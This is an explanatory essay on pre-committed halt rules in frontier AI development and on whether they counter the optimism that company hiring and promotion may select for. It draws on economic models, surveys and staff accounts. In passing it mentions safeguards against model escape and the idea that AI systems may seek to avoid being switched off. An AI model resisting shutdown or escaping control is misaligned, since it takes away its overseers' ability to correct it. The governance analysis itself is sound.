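# Pre-committed halt rules in AI development and whether they counter optimism

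## What a halt rule is and where optimism can enter

A halt rule is a rule, set in advance by a company or regulator, that stops the training, internal use or release of an AI system when a stated condition occurs. Several companies that build the most capable AI systems have written such rules. They think a future system may be able to do serious harm, for instance by guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, and they cannot tell beforehand which system that will be.

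Such a rule might also correct for optimism. People tend to underrate the risks of their own projects, and an organisation may hire and promote the people who worry least. If both happen at an AI company, the people deciding whether to stop are those least likely to see a reason to. A rule written before the project starts could take part of that decision away from them, though it would correct less for their optimism if its wording left more to their judgment.

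A complete halt rule has five parts. The trigger is the finding or event that activates the rule. The decider is the person or body with authority to declare that the trigger has occurred and to order the halt. The required action is stopping a specified activity, such as a training run, internal use of the model, or its release to customers. The resume condition is what someone must show before the activity restarts, and the amendment clause specifies who may change the rule and how.

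### Where the idea came from

Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, published the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Each level paired a set of dangerous abilities with the safeguards they required, and Anthropic committed to pausing training whenever its models' abilities required safeguards it did not yet have. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. It withdrew the commitment in 2026.

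A week after Anthropic's policy appeared, METR published *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which described what any such policy should contain. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and it had advised Anthropic on the policy's text. The paper asked developers to set out the abilities they could not safely handle, the protections they relied on, the tests that would give early warning, their readiness to pause, and how outsiders could check all this.

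The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea extended the idea to a wider group of companies through the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Sixteen companies signed in May 2024, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists four more that joined later. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. If no safeguard could keep a risk below its threshold, they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The commitments were voluntary, and each company was to set its own thresholds with input from governments and other "trusted actors".

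In September 2024 Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, gave the general form of a halt rule in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research institute: if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or development if it needs the time. He called this an "if-then commitment". The name probably comes from Bengio and colleagues (2023), who asked companies in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* to say which safety measures they would take if their systems showed particular dangerous abilities. They feared that "competition and overconfidence" together would lead to corner-cutting. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist best known for his work on errors of judgement, was a co-author.

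Many AI companies have published policies on severe AI risks, generally called safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, and in some places the law now requires them.

An if-then commitment need not involve a halt. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a developer finds that its model could meaningfully help novices to make weapons of mass destruction, and responds with tighter security, limits on use and real-time monitoring, without halting its work. A halt applies when the safeguards are not ready. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director, Painter (2025), described the idea as halting further work on a model's capabilities until the company has put the safeguards in place.

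### A rule for one training run

Here is an invented rule, much shorter than any real one.

> During training, the company tests the model every two weeks on 40 tasks that involve breaking into computer systems. If the model completes 10 or more without human help, the head of safety stops the training run within 24 hours. Training may restart when an outside evaluator confirms in writing that a criminal group would be unlikely to steal the model. The board may change this rule by a two-thirds vote after 30 days' public notice, but not during a halt.

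An outside evaluator is an organization that the developer does not own and that tests its models or reviews its safeguards. The trigger is a score of 10, and the decider is the head of safety. Suppose the company has spent five months and a great deal of money training the model, three weeks remain, and the latest score is 11.

Optimism bias is the tendency to overestimate the chance that one's own plans will turn out well and underestimate the chance that they will turn out badly. Escalation of commitment means continuing a failing course of action because one chose it or has already invested in it. Optimism bias can be present from the start of a project, but escalation of commitment requires prior investment. It should therefore be strongest late in a training run, when the model is likely to be most capable and the tests are most likely to trigger the halt rule.

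Precommitment means binding a later decision now, while pressure and investment affect judgement less. This makes it a natural defence against escalation. It is a weaker defence against optimism bias, because people who write a rule before training starts may already be too sure that the run will turn out well, even though they have invested nothing in it yet. In that case, the rule will reflect their overconfidence.

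### Five decision points

A halt rule still depends on people to write the trigger, read the evidence, order the halt, end it and eventually decide whether to change the rule. Optimism can enter at each of these steps.

Optimism can enter when the trigger is written. Someone had to choose 10 tasks out of 40, and a person who doubts that the model will come near real danger could choose 25 in good faith, to avoid false alarms. Real triggers involve many such choices. In Karnofsky's worked example, the dangerous ability is advising a malicious person through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. To make that testable, he had to specify the person's education (a college degree, no relevant expertise), their money and time (perhaps $50,000 and six months), and what chance of success is too high (for instance, more than 10 percent). Changing any of these figures could change whether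 the same model sets off the trigger.

The rule's writer also has to decide how far below the dangerous level to set the trigger. In 2023 Anthropic planned to test its models each time their "effective compute", a measure that counts both computing power and better training methods, grew fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger at about a sixth of the level it feared. A model just below the trigger at one test could then grow fourfold before the next and still be at about two thirds of that level. But the sixfold margin was a target, and nobody could measure it directly. If the true margin were threefold, the same model would pass the dangerous level before the next test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one framework for leaving no margin, because its halt begins only once a model has passed the critical threshold, so a dangerous model could exist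 for some time before anyone detected it.

Interpreting test scores takes judgment. The model has scored 11, but an engineer points out that two of the tasks closely resemble exercises available online, so the model may have memorised the answers and the real score may be 9. The engineer may be right, since memorisation is a known problem with such tests. It is equally well known that tests can underestimate a model's ability, and a model that scores 8 might score 14 with better prompts, more tools or some further training. An optimist looks for reasons to lower the 11 but doesn't check whether the 8 is too low. Bengio and colleagues observed that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, so low scores deserve at least as much suspicion as high ones.

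Anthropic's 2023 procedure formally allowed for this kind of argument. If a model triggered a test and the next level's safeguards were not ready, the company would pause training and study whether the test had been "overly conservative". If it had, and the model was not close to the next level of risk, Anthropic would build new tests, update its policy and resume training. Some provision like this is hard to avoid, because a bad test should not stop a safe model for ever, but it leaves the developer to judge whether its own test was wrong. Pausing first offers some protection, because those who want to continue have to make their case while training is stopped.

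Ordering the halt is a separate decision, and everyone may accept the score of 11 but still let the run finish because they think three weeks is a short time and the security work will surely be complete by then. Money already spent has the most influence at this step. Advance preparation can make stopping easier, and Anthropic committed in 2023 to manage its plans and finances so that it could afford a pause. It also made one staff member responsible for ensuring that the commitments were carried out and for reporting on them to the board every quarter, noting any deficiencies.

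Once a halt is in force, pressure builds to end it. Each idle week costs money, people get used to the alarming result, and they start to treat a plan for better security as if it were already in place. The condition for resuming has to withstand this pressure. Under Anthropic's first policy, training of a model close to the next level could not resume until the company had defined that level and implemented the corresponding safeguards against theft and escape. The framework in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* required the developer only to specify its critical safeguards, not to prove that they were sufficient, so an optimistic developer could meet the condition quickly.

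Finally, optimism can enter when a company changes the rule, for example by running every test honestly and then raising the trigger from 10 to 20. Sometimes a company should make such a change. Karnofsky expected that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, and a rule that nobody can revise will end up measuring the wrong thing. METR asked only that changes not be "rushed or opaque". Anthropic's 2023 version required the board to approve each change, after consultation with a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company to publish it before it took effect. The invented rule goes further and forbids any change during a halt, so if the trigger turns out to be faulty, the company must stay halted needlessly until it meets the resume condition.

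### Three reasons for not stopping

If a score of 11 requires a halt and the run continues anyway, optimism is only one possible explanation. The people in charge may mistakenly believe that the risk is low. They may know that it is high but have a financial or career interest in continuing. Or they may have sincerely concluded that stopping alone would make matters worse, because a less careful competitor would take the lead. These reasons can be hard to tell apart from outside, and one executive may have all three. A halt rule works better against some of them than others.

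A halt rule is best suited to optimism that comes from a mistaken belief. It does not require anyone to feel worried, only to agree beforehand on what would count as a reason to stop. METR and Painter both presented this as the main attraction, because people who think the danger is remote can sign, expecting that the trigger will not be met for a long time, if ever. The difficulty comes when it is met, because the sceptics must then accept either that they were wrong or that the test was. If the rule leaves them to interpret the result, they can blame the test, which is easier than admitting their own mistake.

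A better-chosen trigger does little when the decider is acting from self-interest, because that person already knows what the evidence shows. A decider whose pay and prospects do not depend on the launch might help, as might a penalty for carrying on. Karnofsky said that, in the long run, nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. METR also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend its policies as a substitute for regulation.

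The judgement that stopping alone does harm can be correct and is not a bias, so early versions of these rules included exceptions for it. Karnofsky's simplest version would free a company from its commitments if a developer not bound by them were close to building more capable models. A company in a tight race could claim to meet that condition most of the time. Anthropic's 2023 exception was narrower, covering only an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. METR's exception would apply when the risk from other developers was unacceptably high and the company had tried every other way to reduce it, including an intensive campaign for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it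 was using the exception and that its own work was no longer safe. By 2025 Painter still regarded the terms as unfinished, and asked what would count as advocating state intervention and how companies should keep the public informed.

Optimism bias can lead a company to the same judgement, because "We are the careful ones, so we had better win" is a flattering belief about its own plans. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders argues for rules that hold up even if their author is wrong, and that help distinguish a justified race from "hubristic self-delusion". METR's duty of disclosure partly meets this aim, because a company can honestly say that its model is dangerous and a rival's is worse only if it believes both. A company chasing revenue also has a strong incentive not to make that statement.

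## How organisations come to be led by optimists: the theory

An organisation can end up with overoptimistic leaders even if nobody in it reasons badly. Economists and decision analysts have described several ways this can happen, most of which involve selection. When a manager picks a project, an engineer picks an employer or a board picks a chief executive, they tend to favour the option that looks best, which it does partly because of luck. Selection of optimists here means hiring, resignation and promotion that leave decisions with people who rate the risk lower than equally informed outsiders do.

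### Picking the option that looks best

In the simplest case, an analyst estimates what each of several projects is worth and picks the one with the highest estimate. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. But a project is more likely to top her list if she overestimated it, so on average the project she picks will turn out worse than she expected. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

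Smith and Winkler illustrated the optimizer's curse with three projects that are all worth zero. The estimates are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks that project should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With ten such projects, the figure would be about 1.54. The disappointment shrinks as the projects' true values move further apart, because the best project then usually has the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler published a correction to their simulated figures for this last effect in 2007, but the direction of the effect did not change.

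Smith and Winkler's remedy was to adjust every estimate before choosing, and they described such methods as "disciplined skepticism". The analyst moves each estimate towards the average value of projects of that kind, and moves it further when her estimates are noisier. If V is the variance of the projects' true values and E is the variance of her errors, she should keep a fraction V/(V + E) of each estimate's distance from the average. When the two variances are equal, she keeps half. In the three-project case the true values do not vary, so she keeps none of the distance, rates every project at zero and is not disappointed.

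An AI company that chose its technical approach because it looked the safest and most profitable of several has probably overrated that approach. The company could correct for this if it had a record of how similar projects turned out, but no such record exists for a kind of system that nobody has built before.

The remedy also requires the analyst to treat her own numbers as noisy measurements. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) models people who have no reason to do that. They begin with different beliefs about a fixed set of actions, which economists call differing priors, and reason correctly from there. Each person takes the action she thinks most likely to succeed, so she is more likely to choose one whose chances she overestimates than one whose chances she underestimates.

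In an invented example, two plans each have a 50% chance of success. Each person believes, independently for each plan, that its chance is either 40% or 60%, and the two beliefs are equally common. People are therefore right on average about both plans. But three people in four rate at least one plan at 60% and will choose such a plan, so the average estimate of the chosen plan's chance is 55%. With five plans it would be over 59%, because almost everyone would rate at least one at 60%.

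Knowing about optimism bias does not give these people much reason to change their minds. Someone who chose the first plan can think that a colleague who chose the second is overrating her chances, and the colleague can think the same of her. Both can agree that people overrate the plans they choose, yet each can sincerely make an exception for herself because she believes her own plan really is better.

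Van den Steen also found that such people tend to credit their choice for success and blame outside causes for failure. Van den Steen (2002) had argued in an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?*, that such biases make it harder to learn from results. Suppose a team gives its safeguards an 80% chance of being sound, while an outsider gives them 50%. Sound safeguards fail a certain test 20% of the time, and unsound ones fail it 70% of the time. If the safeguards fail the test, then by Bayes' rule the team's confidence should drop to 53% (0.16 divided by 0.30) and the outsider's to 22% (0.10 divided by 0.45). Both have reasoned correctly from their prior beliefs, but the team still thinks that its safeguards are probably sound and that it had bad luck with the test. The team would need a second failure to drop to 25%, roughly where the outsider stood after the first.

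This affects how people read the evidence. The engineer who argues that a score of 11 is really a 9 may be honest and careful. If she was confident enough beforehand, she may reasonably conclude that a faulty test is the more likely explanation.

### Who joins and who gets promoted

An optimistic manager would do less harm if her colleagues disagreed with her, but they may not. Van den Steen (2005) explained in *Organizational Beliefs and Managerial Vision* that a manager with strong beliefs about the right course of action attracts employees who hold similar beliefs. This happens through the ordinary working of the labour market, even if nobody screens the applicants.

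Two engineers might have offers from a firm whose manager firmly believes in one technical approach. The first shares that belief, so he expects the manager to back his proposals and the work to succeed. The second thinks the approach will fail, so she expects to spend years on it for nothing or to see her own ideas turned down. At the same salary, he is more likely to accept because the job is worth more to him. The existing staff will often prefer him too. People like to work with those who share their assumptions, as Van den Steen argued in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)*, because they trust such colleagues to make decisions they consider right.

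A firm can gain from this, because shared beliefs give it a direction and make it easier to coordinate. Van den Steen concluded that it may be optimal to hire managers with strong convictions for this reason. His model concerns beliefs about what the firm should do, so it applies to beliefs about risk only to the extent that the two go together. In AI they often will, since someone who expects a product to cause a catastrophe is unlikely to think the firm should build it. But a worried person may join to make the work safer, and if enough people do so, the staff could be more worried than the public. Finding out which tendency is stronger requires evidence about what staff actually believe, which the next section covers.

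Promotion can select again from among those who joined. Goel and Thakor (2008), in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance*, modelled a firm whose managers compete to become chief executive. Overconfidence here means trusting one's own information too much, and so underestimating how widely a project's results could vary. This differs slightly from optimism bias, which concerns how good the results will be. The two can occur separately, but a person who is too sure that nothing unusual will happen will also underrate the chance of a rare disaster.

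In the contest, each manager runs projects, and the board promotes the manager with the best results. Overconfident managers take on riskier projects because they underestimate the risk. Risky projects produce more very good results and more very bad ones, but only the very good ones win a promotion. In a group of ten equally able managers, nine might have results with a standard deviation of one, while the tenth, who is overconfident, has results with a standard deviation of two. The tenth would then come first about 24% of the time, and each of the others about 8.5% of the time. He would also come last about 24% of the time, but when there is only one post to fill, a manager who comes last is no worse off than one who comes second.

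In Goel and Thakor's model, a board trying to maximise the firm's value deliberately promotes overconfident managers, even though they sometimes make investments that destroy value. A risk-averse chief executive invests too little, and some overconfidence offsets this. Past a certain point, more overconfidence lowers the firm's value, and the board dismisses chief executives who have far too much or far too little of it. The model therefore predicts that leaders will be moderately overconfident.

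That is less reassuring for AI than for most industries. The board in the model cares about the firm's value, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on people who own no shares in the company. A board also learns about its managers from their results. If a project has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, 99% of managers who ignored that risk will have clean records, and they will have moved faster than colleagues who took precautions. If the first bad result is the disaster, the board will dismiss the manager too late to prevent it.

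In Goel and Thakor's theory, overconfident chief executives also spend too little on gathering information. Executives who already trust what they know see little point in testing an AI model again, even when a low score may understate what it can do.

### When a dissenter improves decisions

Shared beliefs are not always good for a firm. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) describes conditions under which a firm's owners have a reason to keep someone who disagrees with the leader. The organisation in its model has two members. A decision maker, who has information about the projects, selects one, and an implementer, who may lack that information, carries it out. Each has a favourite project for their own reasons.

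Suppose first that the decision maker and the implementer both prefer project A. She can choose A regardless of her information, and he will work hard on it. He learns nothing from her choice, because she would have made it anyway. Now suppose the implementer prefers project B. If she orders A on weak evidence, he will work on it half-heartedly and it will probably fail, so she has a reason to order A only when the evidence is strong. Knowing this, he can take her order as a sign that A is promising.

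Disagreement thus pushes the decision maker to use her information and makes her orders more believable, but the implementer works less hard on projects he would not have chosen. Landier and colleagues found that the benefits can outweigh the lost effort when the information is useful and uncertainty is high. Both conditions seem to hold when a company is deciding whether a new AI system is dangerous. They also found that dissent can still be best when implementers choose their own employers, and when decision makers have real authority over hiring. So the sorting Van den Steen described may happen even where the firm would be better off without it, and a firm that understood this could recruit people who disagree with its leader.

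Some evidence from ordinary companies points the same way. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005), in *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance*, counted top executives as independent of the chief executive if they had joined the firm before the chief executive was appointed. Firms with a smaller share of such executives tended to be less profitable. However, a firm in trouble may replace many of its executives at once, which would produce the same pattern even if independent executives did not raise profits.

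The implementer in the model, however, can resist only by working less hard, and a large AI company can usually replace one reluctant engineer. A head of safety with the authority to stop a training run is closer to a bank's risk manager, who can refuse a trader's proposed trade. Landier, Sraer and Thesmar adapted their model to that case and examined when the arrangement fails, since formal independence may not be enough. Like Goel and Thakor, they asked what is best for the organisation, but a level of dissent that suits the company may still be too low for the people outside it who bear part of the risk.

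### An invented example

The following figures are invented. They illustrate how much optimism could come from selection alone, and what happens when the people selected write a halt rule.

A planned AI system has a 20% chance of causing serious harm. People's estimates of this risk are unbiased but imprecise. They follow a normal distribution with a mean of 20% and a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, so about two thirds fall between 12% and 28%.

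The company can hire only the half of the population whose estimate is below 20%, because everyone else declines to work there. The average of the lower half of a normal distribution is 0.798 standard deviations below the mean, which here is 0.798 × 8, or about 6.4 points. The average recruit therefore puts the risk at 13.6%.

The company's leaders come from the most optimistic tenth of the population, those whose estimates are below about 9.7%. Since only half the population was willing to join, they come from the most optimistic fifth of the staff, so promotion does not have to be very selective to produce this result. The mean of the lowest tenth of a normal distribution is 1.755 standard deviations below the overall mean. Here that is 1.755 × 8, or about 14 points, so the average leader puts the risk at 6%. This happens without anyone lying, reasoning badly or changing their mind after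 joining.

The leaders now write a halt rule. They agree with everyone else that the company should stop if the risk reaches 15%, so their rule halts development at the test score where they would estimate the risk to be 15%. If they underestimate the risk by the same 14 percentage points at every level, the true risk at that score is 29%.

The true risk was 20% when they wrote the rule, so by their own standard they should already have stopped. The rule looked cautious to them because it called for a halt at two and a half times the risk they thought they were running.

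The result depends on how the leaders' error varies with the true risk. If they underestimate risk by a constant proportion instead of a constant number of percentage points, so that they see a 20% risk as 6%, their trigger would correspond to a true risk of 50%. The models give no basis for choosing between these assumptions, and the calculation below uses the milder one, a constant number of points.

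Escalation of commitment can add to the error later. Suppose that after five months of training, the money spent and the approaching launch make the leaders underestimate the risk by a further 5 points. Without a rule, they would stop when they thought the risk was 15%, but it would really be 34%. With the rule, they would stop at 29%, because they chose the test score before this further error arose.

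| Who sets the stopping point | Underestimate | True risk when the halt begins |
|---|---|---|
| An average member of the population | 0 points | 15% |
| An average recruit, before training | 6.4 points | 21.4% |
| The leaders, before training | 14 points | 29% |
| The leaders, late in training, with no rule | 19 points | 34% |

A rule written by optimists therefore contains the error they had when they wrote it, but it can prevent the error from growing afterwards. In this example, the rule removes 5 points of a 19-point error. It would remove a larger share if selection were weak and the pressure late in a project were strong.

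Even the 5 points are safe only if the leaders cannot reinterpret the trigger, as with a test score. If the rule is to stop when the company's leadership judges the risk to be above 15%, the leaders will apply it with the judgement they have late in training, and the halt will again begin at 34%.

The leaders could in theory correct the trigger. If they knew their risk estimates were 14 percentage points too low, they would set it at the score where they judged the risk to be 1%. But they would have to believe that a risk they sincerely put at 1% was really 15%, and people in the position Van den Steen describes see no reason to believe that. It would be more natural to let someone else choose the score. A later section describes an experiment that compared rules people wrote for themselves with rules imposed on them.

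### What the models leave out

The example assumes that errors across the whole population cancel out, so that the average person is exactly right. But people often make the same mistake. If everyone relies on a published test that misses an important danger, they may all underestimate the risk by 5 points even before selection. The leaders' trigger would then correspond to a true risk of 34%, and the average outsider's trigger to a true risk of 20%. Bringing in outsiders removes the error that comes from selection but not the error that everyone shares.

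It also assumes that insiders and outsiders know the same things. Staff at an AI company may have seen tests and safeguards that the company has not published. Suppose one of those safeguards has cut the true risk from 20% to 12%. Outsiders still estimate 20%, so recruits who estimate 13.6% look like optimists, although they slightly overestimate the risk. The definition of selection of optimists therefore compares leaders with equally informed outsiders. This comparison is hard in practice, because a biased company can always claim that outsiders would be less worried if they had seen what its staff have seen. An outside evaluator with access to the same material could test that claim.

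Better information would also weaken the selection effect. If the errors in people's estimates had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points instead of 8, the most optimistic tenth would give an average estimate of 16.5%, and their trigger would correspond to a true risk of 18.5%. The models therefore predict that leaders will be most biased where informed people disagree most.

Finally, the outsiders may be the biased group, since selection can also favour pessimists. The people who declined to join the company put the risk at 26.4% on average, and the most pessimistic tenth of the population puts it at 34%. If an organisation that campaigns against AI development recruits from that tenth, and its staff write the trigger, a rule meant to stop the company at a risk of 15% would stop it when the true risk was 1%. An outside evaluator that hires mainly people worried about AI could make the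 same mistake to a lesser degree. To judge which group to trust, one would need to compare their predictions on questions that have since been answered, such as how a new model would score on a test. Even that comparison would provide little direct evidence about the chance of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

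## What is known about the beliefs of staff at AI companies

If hiring and promotion favour optimists, an AI company's leaders should rate its risks lower than equally informed outsiders do. Nobody has published a comparison of the two groups. The available evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers in general, accounts by people who resigned, and public statements by staff and chief executives.

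### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts writes in its *FAQ* that she has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest survey ran in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the team emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the team analysed 1,580 responses. In one question, the team asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%.

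These figures are a rough baseline for judging a company's leaders. They are weak evidence about the companies themselves, because the leading ones now publish less at those venues and their staff are probably underrepresented. They do show that people can rate the risk as high without wanting to slow down. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, but only 34% said they would feel most optimistic if AI developed more slowly than it does now, and the same share preferred a faster pace.

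Researchers may also believe in a risk without thinking about it much. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam for University College London, describes a survey of more than 4,000 researchers that included an open question about what worried them. Portfolio reported that only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. Someone who would put the risk at 10% if asked, but otherwise rarely thinks about it, may run a project much as an optimist would.

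Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had papers at a large machine-learning conference, and compared the 111 responses by type of job. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57.

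Selection of optimists would produce this ranking, but the groups were very small. Field's nine averages for safety researchers are all multiples of 1/7, and the nine for industry are all multiples of 1/14, so the comparison probably rests on 7 safety researchers and 14 people in industry. With so few people, the gap of 0.3 between industry and academia could easily be chance. The gap between safety researchers and everyone else is too large for that, but most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and people rarely go into safety research unless they are worried about AI. "Industry" also covered any company that does machine learning, so the figures may include nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The industry group was also the least inclined of the three to agree that safety work wastes time.

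Field also found that people who knew the vocabulary of AI safety tended to be more worried. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. It refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The correlation between knowing the term and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

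Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If so, a company could make its staff less optimistic by teaching them the research. But worry may instead lead people to read more about safety, in which case the company would have to hire different people. A small experiment within the survey gives little evidence that teaching would work. Each respondent read a randomly chosen short text, either one of three warnings about technology or an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions barely changed, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

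Comparisons by employer are rarer still. A reader commenting on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, an older survey of 44 people, noted that respondents from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave much higher estimates of the risk than the others. The institute is a nonprofit whose co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects superhuman AI built with present methods to kill everyone. The difference is some evidence that employers attract people who share their view of the risk, although in this case the shared view was pessimistic.

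### People who left

Saunders spent three years at OpenAI on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than people, and was there when the company drafted its safety framework. The first draft defined a "Critical" level of risk, at which a model could endanger humanity, but did not say whether OpenAI would release such a model. A senior executive asked whether people couldn't imagine a situation in which they would want to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should commit not to release any model at the High or Critical level unless it could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI made the commitment. He later resigned, and by the time he wrote about the discussion, "many or all" of those who had spoken up had also left.

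So worried staff improved the rule while OpenAI was writing it, but were no longer there to read the evidence or press for a halt. This is a problem for any halt rule that relies on judgement, because the people who apply it may be more optimistic than those who wrote it. But this is one man's account of one discussion, and it doesn't show whether the people who took over were any less worried.

Saunders had meant to leave quietly, but he changed his mind after OpenAI gave him and other departing staff agreements under which they could lose shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI took steps to undo these terms once they became public. While the terms were in force, they probably kept other former employees from describing what they had seen.

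An OpenAI employee gave a similar account in an online discussion of why AI companies take risks that their staff might not want. He wrote that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who do join often find the work stressful. Most of those who left did so because they felt unhappy or sidelined, he said, and he could think of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on such worries. He also thought that most employees of any large company have no strong beliefs about where their work is leading. If that is true of OpenAI, selection may have left it mainly with people who have not thought hard about the risk, and a minority who have considered it and judged it to be low. A bad test result should persuade people without a firm opinion more easily than those who have already judged the risk to be low.

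The resignations continued in 2026. Alex Turner, a research scientist, left Google DeepMind in June, and Jonathan Richard Schwarz left after seven years there and turned down offers from other AI companies, as Common Dreams reported in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on the initial and largest stage of training AI models. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and Turner publicly agreed.

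Resignations like these are weaker evidence of selection than they seem. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 are seriously worried, and in one year 30 of the worried resign and say why. If 70 of the other 700 also leave, for better pay or a shorter commute, the worried still make up 30% of the staff. But those 70 have no reason to announce why they left, so outsiders mostly hear about the 30, and it looks like an exodus of worried staff. Evidence of selection would have to show that worried staff leave at a higher rate than their colleagues, or that the company replaces them with people who worry less.

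### People who stayed

Many people who still work at these companies are worried about AI. When Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance of that within ten years at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Jason Wolfe, a researcher at OpenAI, called the current pace "frankly terrifying", according to Common Dreams.

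In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier". The first 1,134 signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two of its other founders. Information Age later reported in *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* that the number of signatories had passed 1,250, and that Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had warned that AI was advancing at a rate "our society might not be ready for".

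The letter is the best evidence against a simple version of the selection theory, in which worried people never reach the top. But signing it did not commit anyone to much. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, pointed out that they were asking to prepare for future coordination, not to change the current pace. Someone who thought the danger was remote could sign it as a precaution. The signatories are also a small fraction of the staff at the four companies, although most of the staff do not build advanced AI, and some who agreed with the letter may have preferred not to sign.

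### Leaders who state high risks and continue

Several senior people have given numerical estimates of the risk from AI. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Amodei and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects estimates from current and former staff, including Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams. The table lists these estimates alongside the median from the AI Impacts survey.

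| Who | Estimate | Of what | Period or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents (median) | 10% | Extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power | No date |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | No date |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
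| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | No date |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, as reported | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

Amodei's range starts at the median researcher's estimate, and Hubinger's figure is higher than that median even though it covers a narrower event and a shorter time. Neither is an optimist by this measure. The comparison is loose because each person was estimating something different, and most of the researchers know much less than Amodei about the newest models. Company heads who talk about extinction in interviews may also be unusual. But given these figures, it is hard to argue that everyone in charge of an AI company thinks the danger is negligible.

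Someone can be pessimistic about AI and still be optimistic about the next model. Hubinger himself said that the risk from present models is low. Suppose a chief executive believes that AI has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next 20 models, and that each model is equally risky. She would then put the risk from any one of them at about 1.1%. A halt rule applies to one model at a time, so if it were triggered by a 5% risk of catastrophe, she could honestly report that each model was below the threshold. Her public estimate of 20% is therefore little evidence of whether she would ever order a halt.

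*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI have all mentioned risks of about 10–25% and have kept developing AI. Optimism about their own companies could explain this, if each leader thinks their own is the most careful. Staff at several competing companies seem to believe this of their employers, and they can't all be right. The leaders' estimates of the overall risk may also be too low. *Making Sense of the Death Race* compares them to the estimate of a builder who has never built a bridge and puts the chance of serious problems at 20%. It adds that none of the people who founded OpenAI in 2015 expected superhuman AI to be very hard to control, so the selection of optimists may have begun with the founders. The paper is by campaigners who expect extinction if anyone builds superhuman AI, so almost any other estimate would look optimistic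 to them.

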